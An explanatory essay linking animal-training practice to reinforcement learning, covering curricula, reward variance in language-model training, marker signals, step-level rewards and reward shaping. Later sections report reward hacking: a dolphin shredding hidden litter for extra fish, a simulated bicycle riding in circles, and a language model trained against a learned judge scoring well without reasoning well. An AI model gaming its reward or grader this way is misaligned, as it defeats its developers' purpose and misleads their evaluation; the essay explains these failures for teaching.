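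All of the students in this work were computer models. Tong and colleagues leave animal tests to future work and suggest some existing mouse tasks as candidates, including one in which mice pick out a target smell from a mixture with up to 14 others. The 2016 paper *Adaptive optimal training of animal behavior* came a little closer to an animal test by fitting a policy-gradient learning rule to records of real rats in training. It then calculated which stimuli would teach a rat fastest, but the faster training happened only in simulation. A proper test would assign mice at random to an adaptive teacher or a standard protocol, and the automated equipment to run it already exists.

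A live trainer would also have to choose the levels of difficulty. The adaptive teacher needs tasks on a single scale, but a scent trail can be made harder in several ways, such as making it longer, more winding or more broken. If one level is too far above the last, learning stalls, and if the levels are too close together, the teacher wastes time checking performance at each. Tong and colleagues tried a version that also adjusts the size of its steps. It beat fixed steps on hard sequences, but they describe this work as preliminary.

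### When learning the components first saves time

Tong's student learns a chain of actions, whereas Lee and colleagues modelled a task whose components operate at the same time. Each component turns an input into a number, and the agent chooses according to the sign of the weighted sum of these numbers. The agent has to learn both the components and their weights. It might already attend to the wrong component, as a mouse might attend to the side on which a light appears when only its brightness matters.

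For two components, Lee and colleagues found that the time needed to learn the whole task directly grows roughly as

$$\tau_{\text{direct}} \sim \frac{2^{T-2}}{\eta\,(T-2)} \cdot \frac{1}{(v_1 v_1^*)^2 + (v_2 v_2^*)^2},$$

where $T$ is the number of choices that must all be right, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the weights the agent starts with, and $v_1^*$ and $v_2^*$ are the correct ones. The first fraction is the time needed to learn one component by itself, so the second gives the cost of direct training in units of that time.

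Suppose the correct weights are 0.96 and 0.28, and the agent starts with them reversed. By the formula, direct training takes about 7 units of time. Learning the two components separately takes 2 units, plus a usually much shorter period to learn the weights. If the two components matter equally and the agent starts with the correct weights, direct training also takes about 2 units, and learning the components first saves no time. In this model, separate training helps most when the learner starts by attending mainly to the wrong component. The advantage also grows with $T$.

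One advantage of direct training is that partly learning one component helps the agent learn the other faster, even though the components are independent. The agent gets all $T$ choices right more often, so it earns more rewards.

Noise can remove that compensation. When Lee and colleagues added a lot of noise to how agents learned the weights and only a little to how they learned the components, agents did much better if they learned the components first. With enough noise in the components themselves, both methods failed.

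These results come from theory and simulation, and they depend on the model's separate networks, simple addition and all-or-nothing reward. Lee and colleagues suspect that related components would make separate training even more useful, because practice on one would help with another. They also note that without separate networks, an agent trained directly might find a different solution that works for one combination of components but fails for another.

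### How much a language model learns from one problem

Developers often use RL to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. In group relative policy optimisation, a common method, the model attempts each problem several times. Training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

Let $p$ be the model's chance of solving the problem, and let a right answer score 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is $p$, so a right answer is $1-p$ above average and a wrong one is $p$ below it. The average squared difference is

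$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

This is the variance of the reward, which roughly measures how much the model can learn from an attempt. It is highest at $p = 0.5$.

If every attempt in the group gets the same score, all of them are average and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the probability of this is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$.

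| Chance of success | Reward variance | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 17% |
| 15% or 85% | 0.13 | 27% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.05 | 66% |

By this calculation, a problem the model solves 20% of the time is as useful as one it solves 80% of the time. The useful range is also wide, because even at those rates about five groups in six give some signal. Many versions of the method divide each difference by the spread of scores within the group, so that all mixed groups affect the weights about equally. In those versions, the last column of the table matters more than the middle one.

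*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports the preference for problems of middling difficulty with a proof that they maximise a lower bound on the model's improvement. They are therefore the safest choice, though a harder problem could still improve the model by more than its guaranteed minimum.

### The 85% rule

Animal trainers' rule of thumb is to raise the criterion when the animal succeeds about 80% of the time. Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) calculated a similar number in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*. Their learner chooses between two options, such as whether dots are drifting left or right. Its judgement of the evidence is noisy, but becomes more precise as it learns. If the noise is normally distributed, the learner's error rate is $F(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the strength of the evidence, $\beta$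 is the learner's precision, and $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Greater precision helps little when the evidence is very strong, because the learner is already nearly always right, or when there is almost no evidence, because the learner is guessing. The error rate falls fastest with improving precision when $\beta\Delta = 1$, where it is 15.9%, or a success rate of about 84%. As the learner improves, the evidence has to become weaker to keep the success rate there.

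The exact figure depends on the noise distribution, and two other distributions give 82% and 75%. Wilson and colleagues confirmed the 85% figure in simulations of a one-layer network, a two-layer network that sorted handwritten digits into two classes, and a model of how monkeys learn to judge moving dots. They trained no animals. They also point out that an ideal statistical learner with a perfect memory would learn equally well from the same examples in any order.

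The best success rate is 85% in this calculation and 50% in the one for language models mainly because guessing is more likely to succeed in the first task. A learner choosing between two options is right half the time by luck, so a 50% success rate means it is getting nothing from the evidence. Guessing almost never solves a maths problem, so a language model that succeeds half the time has real but unreliable skill.

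The trainers' 80% also differs from Wilson and colleagues' 85% in that it is the success rate at which an animal moves up a level, not a rate to maintain throughout training. An animal that moves up at 80% will usually do worse at first on the new level, so its overall average may be well below 80%. The similarity between the two numbers is therefore weak evidence for either.

### Animals that stop working

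Animals need frequent success because they can stop trying, which is a better reason than the 85% rule. Suppose a mouse has a 10% chance of giving up for the day after each failure, never gives up after a success, and has time for at most 100 attempts. It will make about 20 attempts on average at a success rate of 50%, and about 43 at 80%. If each attempt is worth $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, the session is worth 5.0 at 50% and 6.9 at 80%. The best rate is just under 80%.

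That figure comes from invented quitting rates. With a 5% chance of giving up, the best rate falls to about 70%, but any tendency to give up after failure pushes it above 50%.

Laboratories plan for mice that stop working. Under the shared protocol in *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*, a session could end if the mouse had done fewer than 400 trials in 45 minutes, or if its latest responses were more than five times slower than its session median. In *The Virtual-Environment-Foraging Task enables rapid training and single-trial metrics of attention*, experimenters ended sessions early when a mouse stopped licking, running or starting trials. It is unclear from these rules how much failure contributes to stopping, since a mouse may also stop because it has drunk enough. To find out, experimenters could hold groups of mice at different success rates and record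 how long each mouse keeps working.

Tong and colleagues suggest that the values in their model correspond loosely to motivation. When the task gets harder, the animal earns less than it expected and its motivation dips. Motivation recovers after a modest increase in difficulty but may not after a large one. A language model in training, by contrast, makes as many attempts as its developers request, so a run of failures mostly wastes computing time.

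### Choosing problems for language models

Developers can reduce that waste by filtering out problems that are too easy or too hard. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* did this during training, using the model's current success rates, and reports that it consistently improved final performance and reduced the amount of training needed. All of its experiments were on maths. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a Korean language model whose developers removed unsuitable problems before training and filtered again during training. They found that the second filter still brought substantial benefits, which fits the earlier finding that most problems do not stay in the middle band of difficulty.

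Filtering out problems after a few attempts can discard some that the model would eventually learn from. A problem with a 5% success rate produces eight failures in a row about 66% of the time, but 32 in a row only 19% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore gives more attempts to problems that need a larger sample. But the paper cites a finding that, as models improve, more than half of problems give no signal even with 32 attempts. A problem has at least an even chance of giving no signal in that many attempts only if the model solves it about 98% of the time or more, or about 2% or less.

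Other methods change the training problems as the model improves, much as a trainer changes the criterion. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) sets a target difficulty based on the model's recent rewards and always trains on the problems closest to it. *Actor-Curator* (2026) learns which problems to select to improve performance across a fixed range of problems.

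*UI-Mate* (2026), an agent that operates software through its graphical interface, spends part of its practice on the applications where its success rate is furthest below its average. This could direct practice to applications where the agent almost never succeeds and so learns little. The designers limit this risk by capping the extra practice for each application and using a broad mix for the rest of the training. They also exclude applications where the test environment often breaks, so that a software fault does not count as a lack of skill.

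Simply arranging problems from easy to hard has done much less for language models. *Logic-RL* (2025) trained a model on logic puzzles involving three to seven people. Training on the sizes in order gave slightly higher scores in the middle of training than mixing them together, but the difference was too small to justify the extra complexity. *RAG-RL* (2025) trained models to answer questions using a set of passages, some of them irrelevant. Sorting the examples by the number of irrelevant passages gave no consistent or significant advantage over shuffling them.

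*Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) found that a planned training order made results more reliable. It fine-tuned language models to write neural network designs, and at most steps a random order reached the same peak performance. But results varied more under the random order, and at one point the model produced no working designs in 15 tries, which never happened with the planned order.

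*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) trained RL agents on sequences of six environments. A planned sequence reached a 100% success rate with every training budget, while thirty random sequences of the same length averaged 63% even with a longer budget. Sorting the random sequences by complexity helped only slightly, so the choice of environments probably mattered more than their order.

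Comparisons like these depend heavily on the baseline. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses an unusually full set of baselines, including choosing tasks at random, choosing tasks with success rates between 10% and 90%, and spending the whole budget on the target task. Without the last one, a study could show that a curriculum beats a random order but miss that it is worse than no curriculum.

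The null results for language models probably reflect how much the models can already do. *RAG-RL* suggests this explanation for its own findings, since its model was fairly good at the task before RL began. In a mixed set of problems, those that the model always fails give no signal, so the easier ones drive the early updates, and harder ones contribute once the model begins to solve them. A mixed set can therefore work as a curriculum without anyone ordering it. This fails when the set contains no problems that the learner can sometimes solve, as happened to the agent that trained only on the hardest scent trails.

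## Dolphins, the whistle and delayed reward

The mice at the wheel got sugar water within moments of a correct turn, but a dolphin trainer cannot deliver a fish at the top of a jump. By the time the dolphin has landed and swum back for the fish, it has done several other things, and the fish may strengthen any of them. RL researchers call this the credit assignment problem, in which the learner has to work out which earlier action deserves credit for a later reward. Marine mammal trainers deal with it by blowing a whistle the moment the dolphin does what they want to reward.

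### From target pole to jump

*It Takes More Than Fish* (Kuczaj and Xitco, 2002) describes how a dolphin typically learns to jump. The trainer puts a target pole in the water and at first rewards the dolphin for coming near it. The trainer then tightens the criterion until the dolphin has to touch the pole. Next the trainer moves the pole, and the dolphin has to follow it while staying in contact to earn a reward. Once the dolphin follows reliably, the trainer can lead it through a particular jump by moving the pole through the air, again in small steps.

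A dolphin rescued from a beach may need an earlier stage, because it has probably never eaten dead fish and is wary of people. The trainer slaps a fish on the water, and the dolphin comes to investigate the noise and finds the fish. Once it is eating the fish, the trainer can reward it for coming to the slap.

### Why the whistle sounds during the action

A whistle means nothing to an untrained dolphin. The trainer blows it and immediately gives a fish, and after a short series of these pairings the whistle can serve as a marker. Skinner had proposed using a sound this way in a magazine article for the public, and in 1952 he took 20 minutes to teach a reporter's Dalmatian to jump up a wall, using a camera flash as the signal. According to *Advances in Husbandry Training in Marine Mammal Care Programs* (Brando, 2010), Keller Breland brought the idea to marine mammal training, where trainers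 call the signal a bridge.

Pryor and Chase (2014), in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior*, stress that the trainer should sound the marker during the action, not after it. A whistle at the top of a jump marks the height, while a whistle two seconds later might mark the splash or the turn for home. They recommend a brief, distinctive and initially neutral signal. Most marine mammal trainers had settled on the whistle by 1963, partly because it is audible in air and under water.

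The whistle also ends the exercise, since dolphins learn to return for a reward when they hear it. A trainer who wants seven leaps in a row can therefore prompt each new leap with the pole and wait until the last one to blow the whistle.

### Laboratory evidence on delay

Delaying a reward can greatly slow learning without preventing it. *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities* describes rats that learned to make a correct choice despite a five-second delay, although they needed a median of 580 trials. Rats that got an immediate signal of the coming food needed about 20. Pryor and Chase cite a 1948 experiment by the psychologist G. R. Grice as showing that a half-second delay can result in little or no learning, but that is too strong as a general rule.

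In 1979 Lieberman, McIntosh and Thomas found that rats could learn with much longer delays before a reward if something striking happened straight after their choice. *Marking in a Visual Operant Discrimination in Pigeons* (Edgar, 1984) describes the procedure. After a rat chose one side of a T-shaped maze, the experimenter at once picked it up, moved it elsewhere for a minute, then put it back at the start, where it found food if it had chosen correctly. The rats learned well. In a later experiment with a two-minute delay, groups that got a two-second light, a burst of noise or handling after choosing all learned, while a group that got none of these did not.

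The light, noise or handling followed wrong choices as well as right ones, so it could not have worked as a reward for being right. Lieberman and colleagues suggested that a striking event makes the rat search its memory for a cause, and that the rat then remembers its choice better when the food arrives. They called this marking. Consistent with this, rats learned more slowly when the event came 30 seconds after the choice. But noise just before the choice helped as much as noise just after it, which a backward search through memory cannot explain. The team concluded that striking events also sharpen attention to whatever comes next.

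Edgar looked for the same marking effect in pigeons and found none in eight experiments. It appeared clearly in three more, in which the start of a trial was not signaled. Marking therefore seems to be real but sensitive to the procedure used.

A trainer's whistle follows only correct behaviour and signals that food is coming. *Marking and bridging versus conditioned reinforcement* (Williams, 1991) compared tones that followed only correct choices with tones that followed every choice. Four rats chose between two levers, with a light or a noise showing which was correct, and food came 3, 6 or 12 seconds after a correct choice. When a tone filled the delay after correct choices only, the rats needed 31% as many trials to learn as they did with no tone. With a short tone after correct choices only, they needed 41%. Tones after every choice gave no benefit, with figures of 105% for the long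 tone and 98% for the short one.

This is the best laboratory support for the whistle, because the arrangement that worked is the one trainers use. But the evidence comes from four rats, one of which died before the end, and all of them experienced the delays in the same order.

### Clickers compared with words and with food alone

Dog trainers usually use a clicker, a small device that makes a sharp sound. Wood compared it with the spoken word "good" in *Clicker Bridging Stimulus Efficacy*, teaching 20 shelter dogs, ten in each group, to touch a target with their noses. In Gordon's interview *From Pipe Dream to Positive*, Wood says the dogs needed an average of 36 minutes and 83 treats with the clicker, and 59 minutes and 126 treats with the word. The gap was widest when the dogs started something new. They learned to move to the target in 7 tries with the clicker and 17 with the word. Once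 they knew the behaviour, the two signals worked equally well.

Wood had no group that got food without a signal, so the result could mean that clicks help or that "good" hinders. Wood also trained the dogs personally and knew which group each was in.

Studies that include a food-only group mostly find no advantage for clickers. *Function matters* (Dorey and Cox, 2018) reviewed the controlled research and found no benefit in four of five studies. One trained 48 horses to press a lever, with or without a buzzer before the food, and another trained 60 horses to touch a traffic cone. Smith and Davis (2008) used the cone task with dogs and found that a clicker did not shorten training, although the clicker-trained dogs kept responding for longer once the food stopped. The fourth study compared clicks with praise, not with food alone. In the fifth, dwarf goats learned faster with a tone for correct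 answers, but they also heard a different tone for wrong ones. Dorey and Cox also describe a study of 51 dogs learning to open a bread box, which found no difference between a clicker, praise and food alone.

*The click is not the trick* (Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test, with 254 shelter puppies in three experiments. In each experiment, one group got only food, one heard a click before the food, and one heard the made-up word "chee" before the food. The first experiment trained puppies to sit for gradually longer periods. The food-only group sat longest, followed by the clicker group and then the "chee" group, which sat for significantly less time than the food-only group. The second experiment asked puppies to touch a cone while the trainer stood progressively further away, and the third asked them to touch particular wooden blocks. Neither found a significant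 difference between the groups. The clicker and food-only groups differed by 0.09 standard deviations in the second experiment and 0.01 in the third.

These experiments could have missed a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely under the conditions they tested. In the first experiment, food arrived within about three seconds on average in every group and the puppies could see the trainer throughout, so a marker could add little. That experiment also makes Wood's result look more like a disadvantage of using a spoken word than a benefit of clicking. None of these studies tested anything like the case of a dolphin 50 metres from the boat.

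### Is the whistle itself a reward?

A conditioned reinforcer is a signal that has become rewarding through pairing with food. If the whistle is a conditioned reinforcer, it strengthens the jump directly. It may instead only mark the moment of the jump, helping the dolphin connect the jump with the fish, in which case the fish strengthens the jump.

Kuczaj and Xitco point out that the dolphin's reward schedule depends on whether the whistle only marks correct behaviour or is itself a reward. Marine mammal trainers often reward correct behaviour unpredictably, partly because animals then tend to persist for longer when rewards stop. Suppose a trainer whistles for 30 correct jumps and gives a fish for ten of them. If the whistle is only a marker, the dolphin has been rewarded for a third of its jumps. If the whistle is a reward, the dolphin has been rewarded for all of them, and the schedule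 is much less variable than the trainer intended.

Many clicker trainers follow every click with food, even a click made by mistake. They can still vary the reward schedule by not clicking for some correct responses.

Williams's experiments with rats suggest that such signals do become rewarding. Dorey and Cox reply that nobody has shown this for clickers in ordinary training. The horses in the buzzer study later learned to press a flap for the buzzer alone, but they pushed it with their noses, as they had pushed the lever, so they may have been repeating an old habit. Smith and Davis's dogs persisted after the food stopped, but the clicks continued, which may have made the change harder to notice. Kuczaj and Xitco proposed a better test, which would compare the usual whistle with a pure marking signal and with no signal, all on the same fish schedule.

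### The whistle as a learned value

RL has a close counterpart to a signal that gains its worth from what follows. Temporal-difference learning gives each state a value, $V(s)$, which estimates the reward still to come. After each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the value changes by

$$\Delta V(s) = \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\right].$$

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the learner expected and what it now has reason to expect. Tong and colleagues' simulated students learned by a similar rule.

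Suppose a simulated dolphin jumps, hears the whistle, returns to the trainer and then gets a fish worth 1. All values start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 1.

| After trial | Jump | Whistle | Back at the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The first fish raises only the value of being back at the trainer. On the second trial, the whistle leads to a state already worth 0.5, so the whistle's value rises by half of that. The jump gains value on the third trial. Eventually all three values approach 1, and the fish produces no error because the learner fully expects it.

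In real training, some jumps miss the criterion. Suppose half of them meet it, the trainer whistles only for those, and the learner's value estimates have settled. The whistle is worth 1, silence is worth 0, and a jump is worth 0.5 before the learner knows whether the whistle will follow. The whistle then produces a prediction error of +0.5, silence produces one of −0.5, and the fish produces none. The fish keeps the whistle valuable, but the errors that teach the learner which jumps to make come from the whistle or its absence.

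Real animals also respond to the gap between what they get and what they expected. Kuczaj and Xitco describe rats that ran more slowly down a runway when their reward fell from 22 food pellets to 2, and others that ran faster when it rose from 2 to 22.

The model fits Williams's result, because a tone that follows both right and wrong choices cannot show which was right. The model does not explain why such signals helped Lieberman's rats. Some RL algorithms keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent states or actions, so that a late reward can update them directly. In an RL version of marking, a striking event would make one entry in that record fade more slowly. Standard traces do not do this.

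The comparison is also limited because the whistle conveys the judgement of a trainer who watched the jump. An agent that learns values from a final reward must estimate them from its own experience, without that help.

### Victory squeals

When dolphins catch a fish, they make a burst of rapid pulses that researchers call a victory squeal. *To Know When a Dolphin Catches a Fish* (Ridgway, Todd and colleagues, 2015) reports similar sounds after a trainer's whistle signals that a fish is coming. During training, the squeal moves from the catch to the whistle, much as value moves in the table. Dolphins also squeal when the signal is the end of a continuous tone, so they are not simply copying a whistle.

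Dibble, Van Alstyne and Ridgway (2016), in *Dolphins Signal Success by Producing a Victory Squeal*, looked for squeals when a dolphin had finished a task but no whistle had sounded. Three US Navy dolphins with 28 to 45 years in the programme wore cameras while working in and around San Diego Bay. They squealed 220 times in 104 trials. One dolphin had to find a swimmer and press a marking device against them. She squealed at all 19 contacts, including seven where the device failed to release its float. After these failures she would cut the squeal short and try again. Another dolphin squealed as she reached a floating disc in 35 of 62 trials.

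Only 67 of the 220 squeals came with the final task, while 95 came as the dolphins surfaced at the boat, where the fish was. Dibble and colleagues interpret the squeals as an expression of emotion, possibly driven by dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Nobody has measured dopamine release in dolphins, but in monkeys, dopamine cells that first respond to food later respond to a signal that predicts it. Temporal-difference learning produces the same pattern.

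The squeals probably track expected reward better than surprise. These dolphins had done similar work for decades, so success can't have surprised them much. The timing of the disc squeals also supports this, since 34 of the 35 began just before contact. The shortened squeals suggest that the expectation falls quickly when something goes wrong. Expectations can also attach to the wrong object. In early training, dolphins sometimes pressed their noses to an underwater microphone as if it were a target pole, and often squealed when they touched it. But Dibble and colleagues recorded only experienced animals, so they did not observe the squeal moving from the whistle to the finished task.

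### Step-level rewards for language models

A language model may write hundreds of lines of reasoning before a program checks its answer. If the model is rewarded only for the outcome, the simplest training methods make every line of a successful attempt more likely, including mistakes that the model later corrected. Step-level reward, the closest equivalent to the whistle in language model training, scores the lines or actions along the way, often with a second model called a process reward model.

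Several groups have reported gains over outcome-only reward. Setlur and colleagues, in work presented in 2025, rewarded each step by how much it changed the chance of reaching a correct answer. A step that raises the chance from 30% to 60% earns 0.3, and a next step that lowers it to 50% loses 0.1. This change is a prediction error in the sense above. The method made RL five to six times more sample-efficient and raised accuracy by more than 6%. Cui and colleagues' PRIME method, also from 2025, learns its step scores from final outcomes and keeps updating them during training. It reached the same training reward as the outcome-only version 2.5 times faster, and its final reward was 6.9% higher.

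Crediting each action separately can also help agents that take many actions. Feng and colleagues (2025) did this by comparing actions that a model took from the same situation in different attempts, without a second model to judge them. Compared with giving every action in an attempt the same credit, this raised success by more than 12 percentage points on simulated household tasks and more than 9 on a shopping website.

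DeepSeek came to the opposite conclusion when it developed its R1 model in January 2025. An early version, rewarded only for correct answers and the right format, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek also tried process reward models and gave them up. It found that steps are hard to define and judge, and that a model trained against a learned judge learns to score well without reasoning well.

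Cheng and colleagues (2025) identified one cause of such failures, which is that most methods add up the scores of a solution's steps. Suppose one solution has two steps that score 0.8 each, and another has three that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The second has the higher total, 2.0 against 1.6, although its last step is probably wrong. When Cheng and colleagues added up the scores, training collapsed almost immediately. When they judged a solution by its worst remaining step instead, the model matched the performance of outcome-based training in 30% as many training steps.

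Rewarding changes in the chance of success also avoids this problem. The changes add up to the final chance minus the starting chance, so extra steps add no reward by themselves.

The positive results all came from models with at most about nine billion parameters, while DeepSeek's had 671 billion, so the gains may not carry over to the largest models. Most of the methods that worked also tied their step scores to final outcomes. A dolphin trainer doesn't need to do this, because anyone can see how high a dolphin jumped, but it may not be clear whether a line of a proof is useful until the proof is finished.

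### Chains of behaviour

Some tasks are too long to shape as one behaviour. Kuczaj and Xitco give the example of a sea lion that dives into a pool, swims to the far end, props itself up on the edge and roars at the crowd. In forward chaining, the trainer teaches the dive first, then adds the swim, and so on. In backward chaining, the trainer starts with the roar, then teaches the sea lion to prop itself up and roar, and works back to the dive.

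In theory, backward chaining has a clear advantage because the roar always comes just before the fish, and each new behaviour leads into one that the sea lion already knows leads to a fish. In forward chaining, the fish moves further from the dive every time the chain grows. Tong and colleagues' students learned their sequences forwards, and they could lose a mastered step whenever the criterion moved beyond it.

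The evidence is less clear than the theory. Early laboratory work favoured backward chaining, but later work suggested that forward chaining can be just as effective. Marine mammal trainers mostly teach the behaviours separately and then link them, starting from the last. Kuczaj and Xitco knew of little evidence on forward chaining in marine mammals and called for a direct comparison.

RL researchers use backward chaining, which they call a reverse curriculum. Florensa and colleagues (2017) started simulated robots close to the goal and moved the starting points outwards, choosing places where the robot sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. In 2018 Salimans and Chen trained an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which random play almost never scores. They started it near the end of a recorded human game and moved the start earlier once it matched the human's remaining score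 in at least 20% of attempts. The agent eventually scored 74,500 when playing from the beginning. Xi and colleagues (2024) did the same with worked solutions to reasoning problems. The language model first had to finish a nearly complete solution, then write more and more of it. This beat ordinary RL by 4.1 points on average across eight tasks.

These methods must start the learner near the goal. A simulator can load any saved state, and a language model can continue any text. A trainer can call a sea lion to the edge of the pool and ask for a roar, but cannot start a dolphin at the top of a jump.

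### Satiation and rewards other than fish

Fish is less rewarding to a dolphin that has just eaten. Laboratories used to keep animals hungry so that food would work as a reward, but most marine mammal facilities give each animal its full daily ration regardless of how it performs. Kuczaj and Xitco conclude that fish probably matters less than many trainers believe. A dolphin that isn't hungry may treat a fish much like the whistle, as a sign that it did the right thing, and may work mainly for the trainer's company or to keep itself occupied.

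In one experiment, rats had to lick a drinking tube to unlock a running wheel. Thirsty rats drank and ignored the wheel. Rats that were not thirsty licked the tube, ran until the wheel stopped, and licked again to restart it. Running had become the reward for drinking, so what works as a reinforcer depends on the animal's state. Trainers therefore vary what they offer, and Brando lists social contact, toys and changes to the surroundings alongside fish.

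For six months, a young killer whale learned show and veterinary behaviours without any food in sessions. Staff fed it at random times of day and rewarded it with rubs, play and objects. Kuczaj and Xitco report that it learned as quickly as other whales. This shows that food in sessions is not necessary, but the evidence comes from one whale. Kuczaj and Xitco also give no figures for the comparison, and Kuczaj was involved in the original report. They doubt that the method will spread, because trainers must work hard to keep every session interesting.

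A standard RL agent never becomes sated, so nothing inside it limits how long it will keep collecting a badly chosen reward. Designers can build in satiation by rewarding the agent for reducing a need. Suppose the need is the square of the difference between the number of fish eaten and a daily target of ten. The first fish reduces the need from 100 to 81 and earns 19, the tenth earns 1, and the eleventh earns -1. The agent must also be able to observe how much it has eaten, or it can't tell when to stop.

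## A dolphin rewarded for each piece of litter

In a well-known case, trainers in Gulfport, Mississippi, gave dolphins fish for each piece of litter the animals brought up from the pool. Kelly, a bottlenose dolphin, reportedly hid paper under a rock, tore off small pieces and traded them one at a time. The trainers wanted a clean pool, but they rewarded the number of pieces. That number was a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that someone rewards in place of what they want. RL researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

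### Where the story comes from

Kelly became famous through a 2003 Guardian article by Anuschka de Rohan, according to Sunny Skyz's *A Dolphin Named Kelly Was So Smart, She Trained Her Humans* (2022), one of many retellings. The article described the rock, the torn paper and the fish for each piece. Now I Know's *So Long and Thanks for All the Fish* also cites the Guardian for the story that Kelly baited gulls with fish and traded the gulls for more fish, so that story is equally old. Other details came later, such as the five or six fish per sheet in FunFactz's *A Dolphin Named Kelly Invented Her Own Economy and Trained Her Trainers*, a figure the Guardian article does not give.

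The best later source is Eveleth's 2018 magazine article, *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin*. Eveleth interviewed Tim Hoffland, who became director of training at Gulfport's Marine Life Oceanarium in 1991 and worked with Kelly for about 15 years. Kelly got the same amount of fish whatever the size of the litter. While other dolphins searched the pool, she often swam straight to the bottom. Hoffland says staff found a pile of rubbish under the rocks when they drained the pool to replace some glass, so a named witness supports the claim that she hid litter. Eveleth also writes that Kelly brought trainers small pieces, but does not describe her tearing paper, so the 2003 article remains the source for that detail.

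The Guardian article places Kelly at the Institute for Marine Mammal Studies, while Eveleth places her at the oceanarium. Moby Solangi has led both, which may explain the difference. Solangi did not respond to Eveleth's request for comment, and the institute does not seem to have published a statement or data on the litter trading.

In *Role of Peers in Cultural Innovation and Cultural Transmission*, Kuczaj, Makecha and colleagues (2006) recorded 317 kinds of play among 16 of the oceanarium's dolphins between 1997 and 2001, around the time of the story. They counted only play that trainers never rewarded, which excludes trading litter for fish. They found that calves tended to copy new games from other dolphins. This makes it plausible that gull-baiting spread among the calves, as some retellings claim, but does not confirm it.

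Eveleth credits Kelly with planning, delaying gratification and trying to keep her strategy secret. A simpler explanation is that a piece of paper once tore off by accident and earned her a fish while the rest stayed under the rock, and that the fish reinforced fetching small pieces. Ted Turner, a vice president at the Bahamas resort where Kelly later lived, attributes all her behaviour to what trainers have reinforced. The anecdote doesn't show which account is right, but an RL agent can exploit a proxy without any plan to cheat.

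### Paying by the piece or by the amount

Suppose Kelly finds a 600 cm² sheet of paper. At one fish per item, she gets one fish for the whole sheet but ten if she brings it in ten pieces. The trainer could instead give one fish for every 60 cm² of litter removed and deduct one for every 60 cm² that goes back into the pool. Since the trainer can't take back fish already given, the deduction would come out of later rewards.

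| What Kelly does | One fish per item | One fish per 60 cm², all litter measured | One fish per 60 cm², only visible litter measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over the whole sheet | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Hands over ten pieces | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hands over ten pieces, puts five back, hands those over again | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves the sheet hidden under a rock | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Rewarding the dolphin for the net amount of litter removed takes away its incentive to tear up paper or recycle it. But a trainer who judges the pool by eye will reward hiding a sheet of paper as much as removing it. Area is also still a proxy for harm. Hoffland recalls visitors dropping batteries and pacifiers into the water. A small battery would earn a fraction of a fish, although it is probably more dangerous to a dolphin than paper.

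### The bicycle that rode in circles

RL researchers met a similar problem in the 1990s. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the part of each lap that took it towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

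Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a simplified version. An agent moves along a row of four positions and gets a reward of −1 for each move, except the final move to the goal, which earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 to the reward for each move towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. With no time limit, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough earns more than one that finishes.

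The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 for each step back. A round trip then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything. This is the same correction as penalizing Kelly for litter that goes back into the pool.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this correction into a general method. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might estimate how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the usual reward plus

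$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an episode passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The added rewards, discounted like all the others, come to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}[\gamma\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})]$$

$$= \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

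Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If the last potential is zero, shaping changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and the policy that was best without shaping is still best with it.

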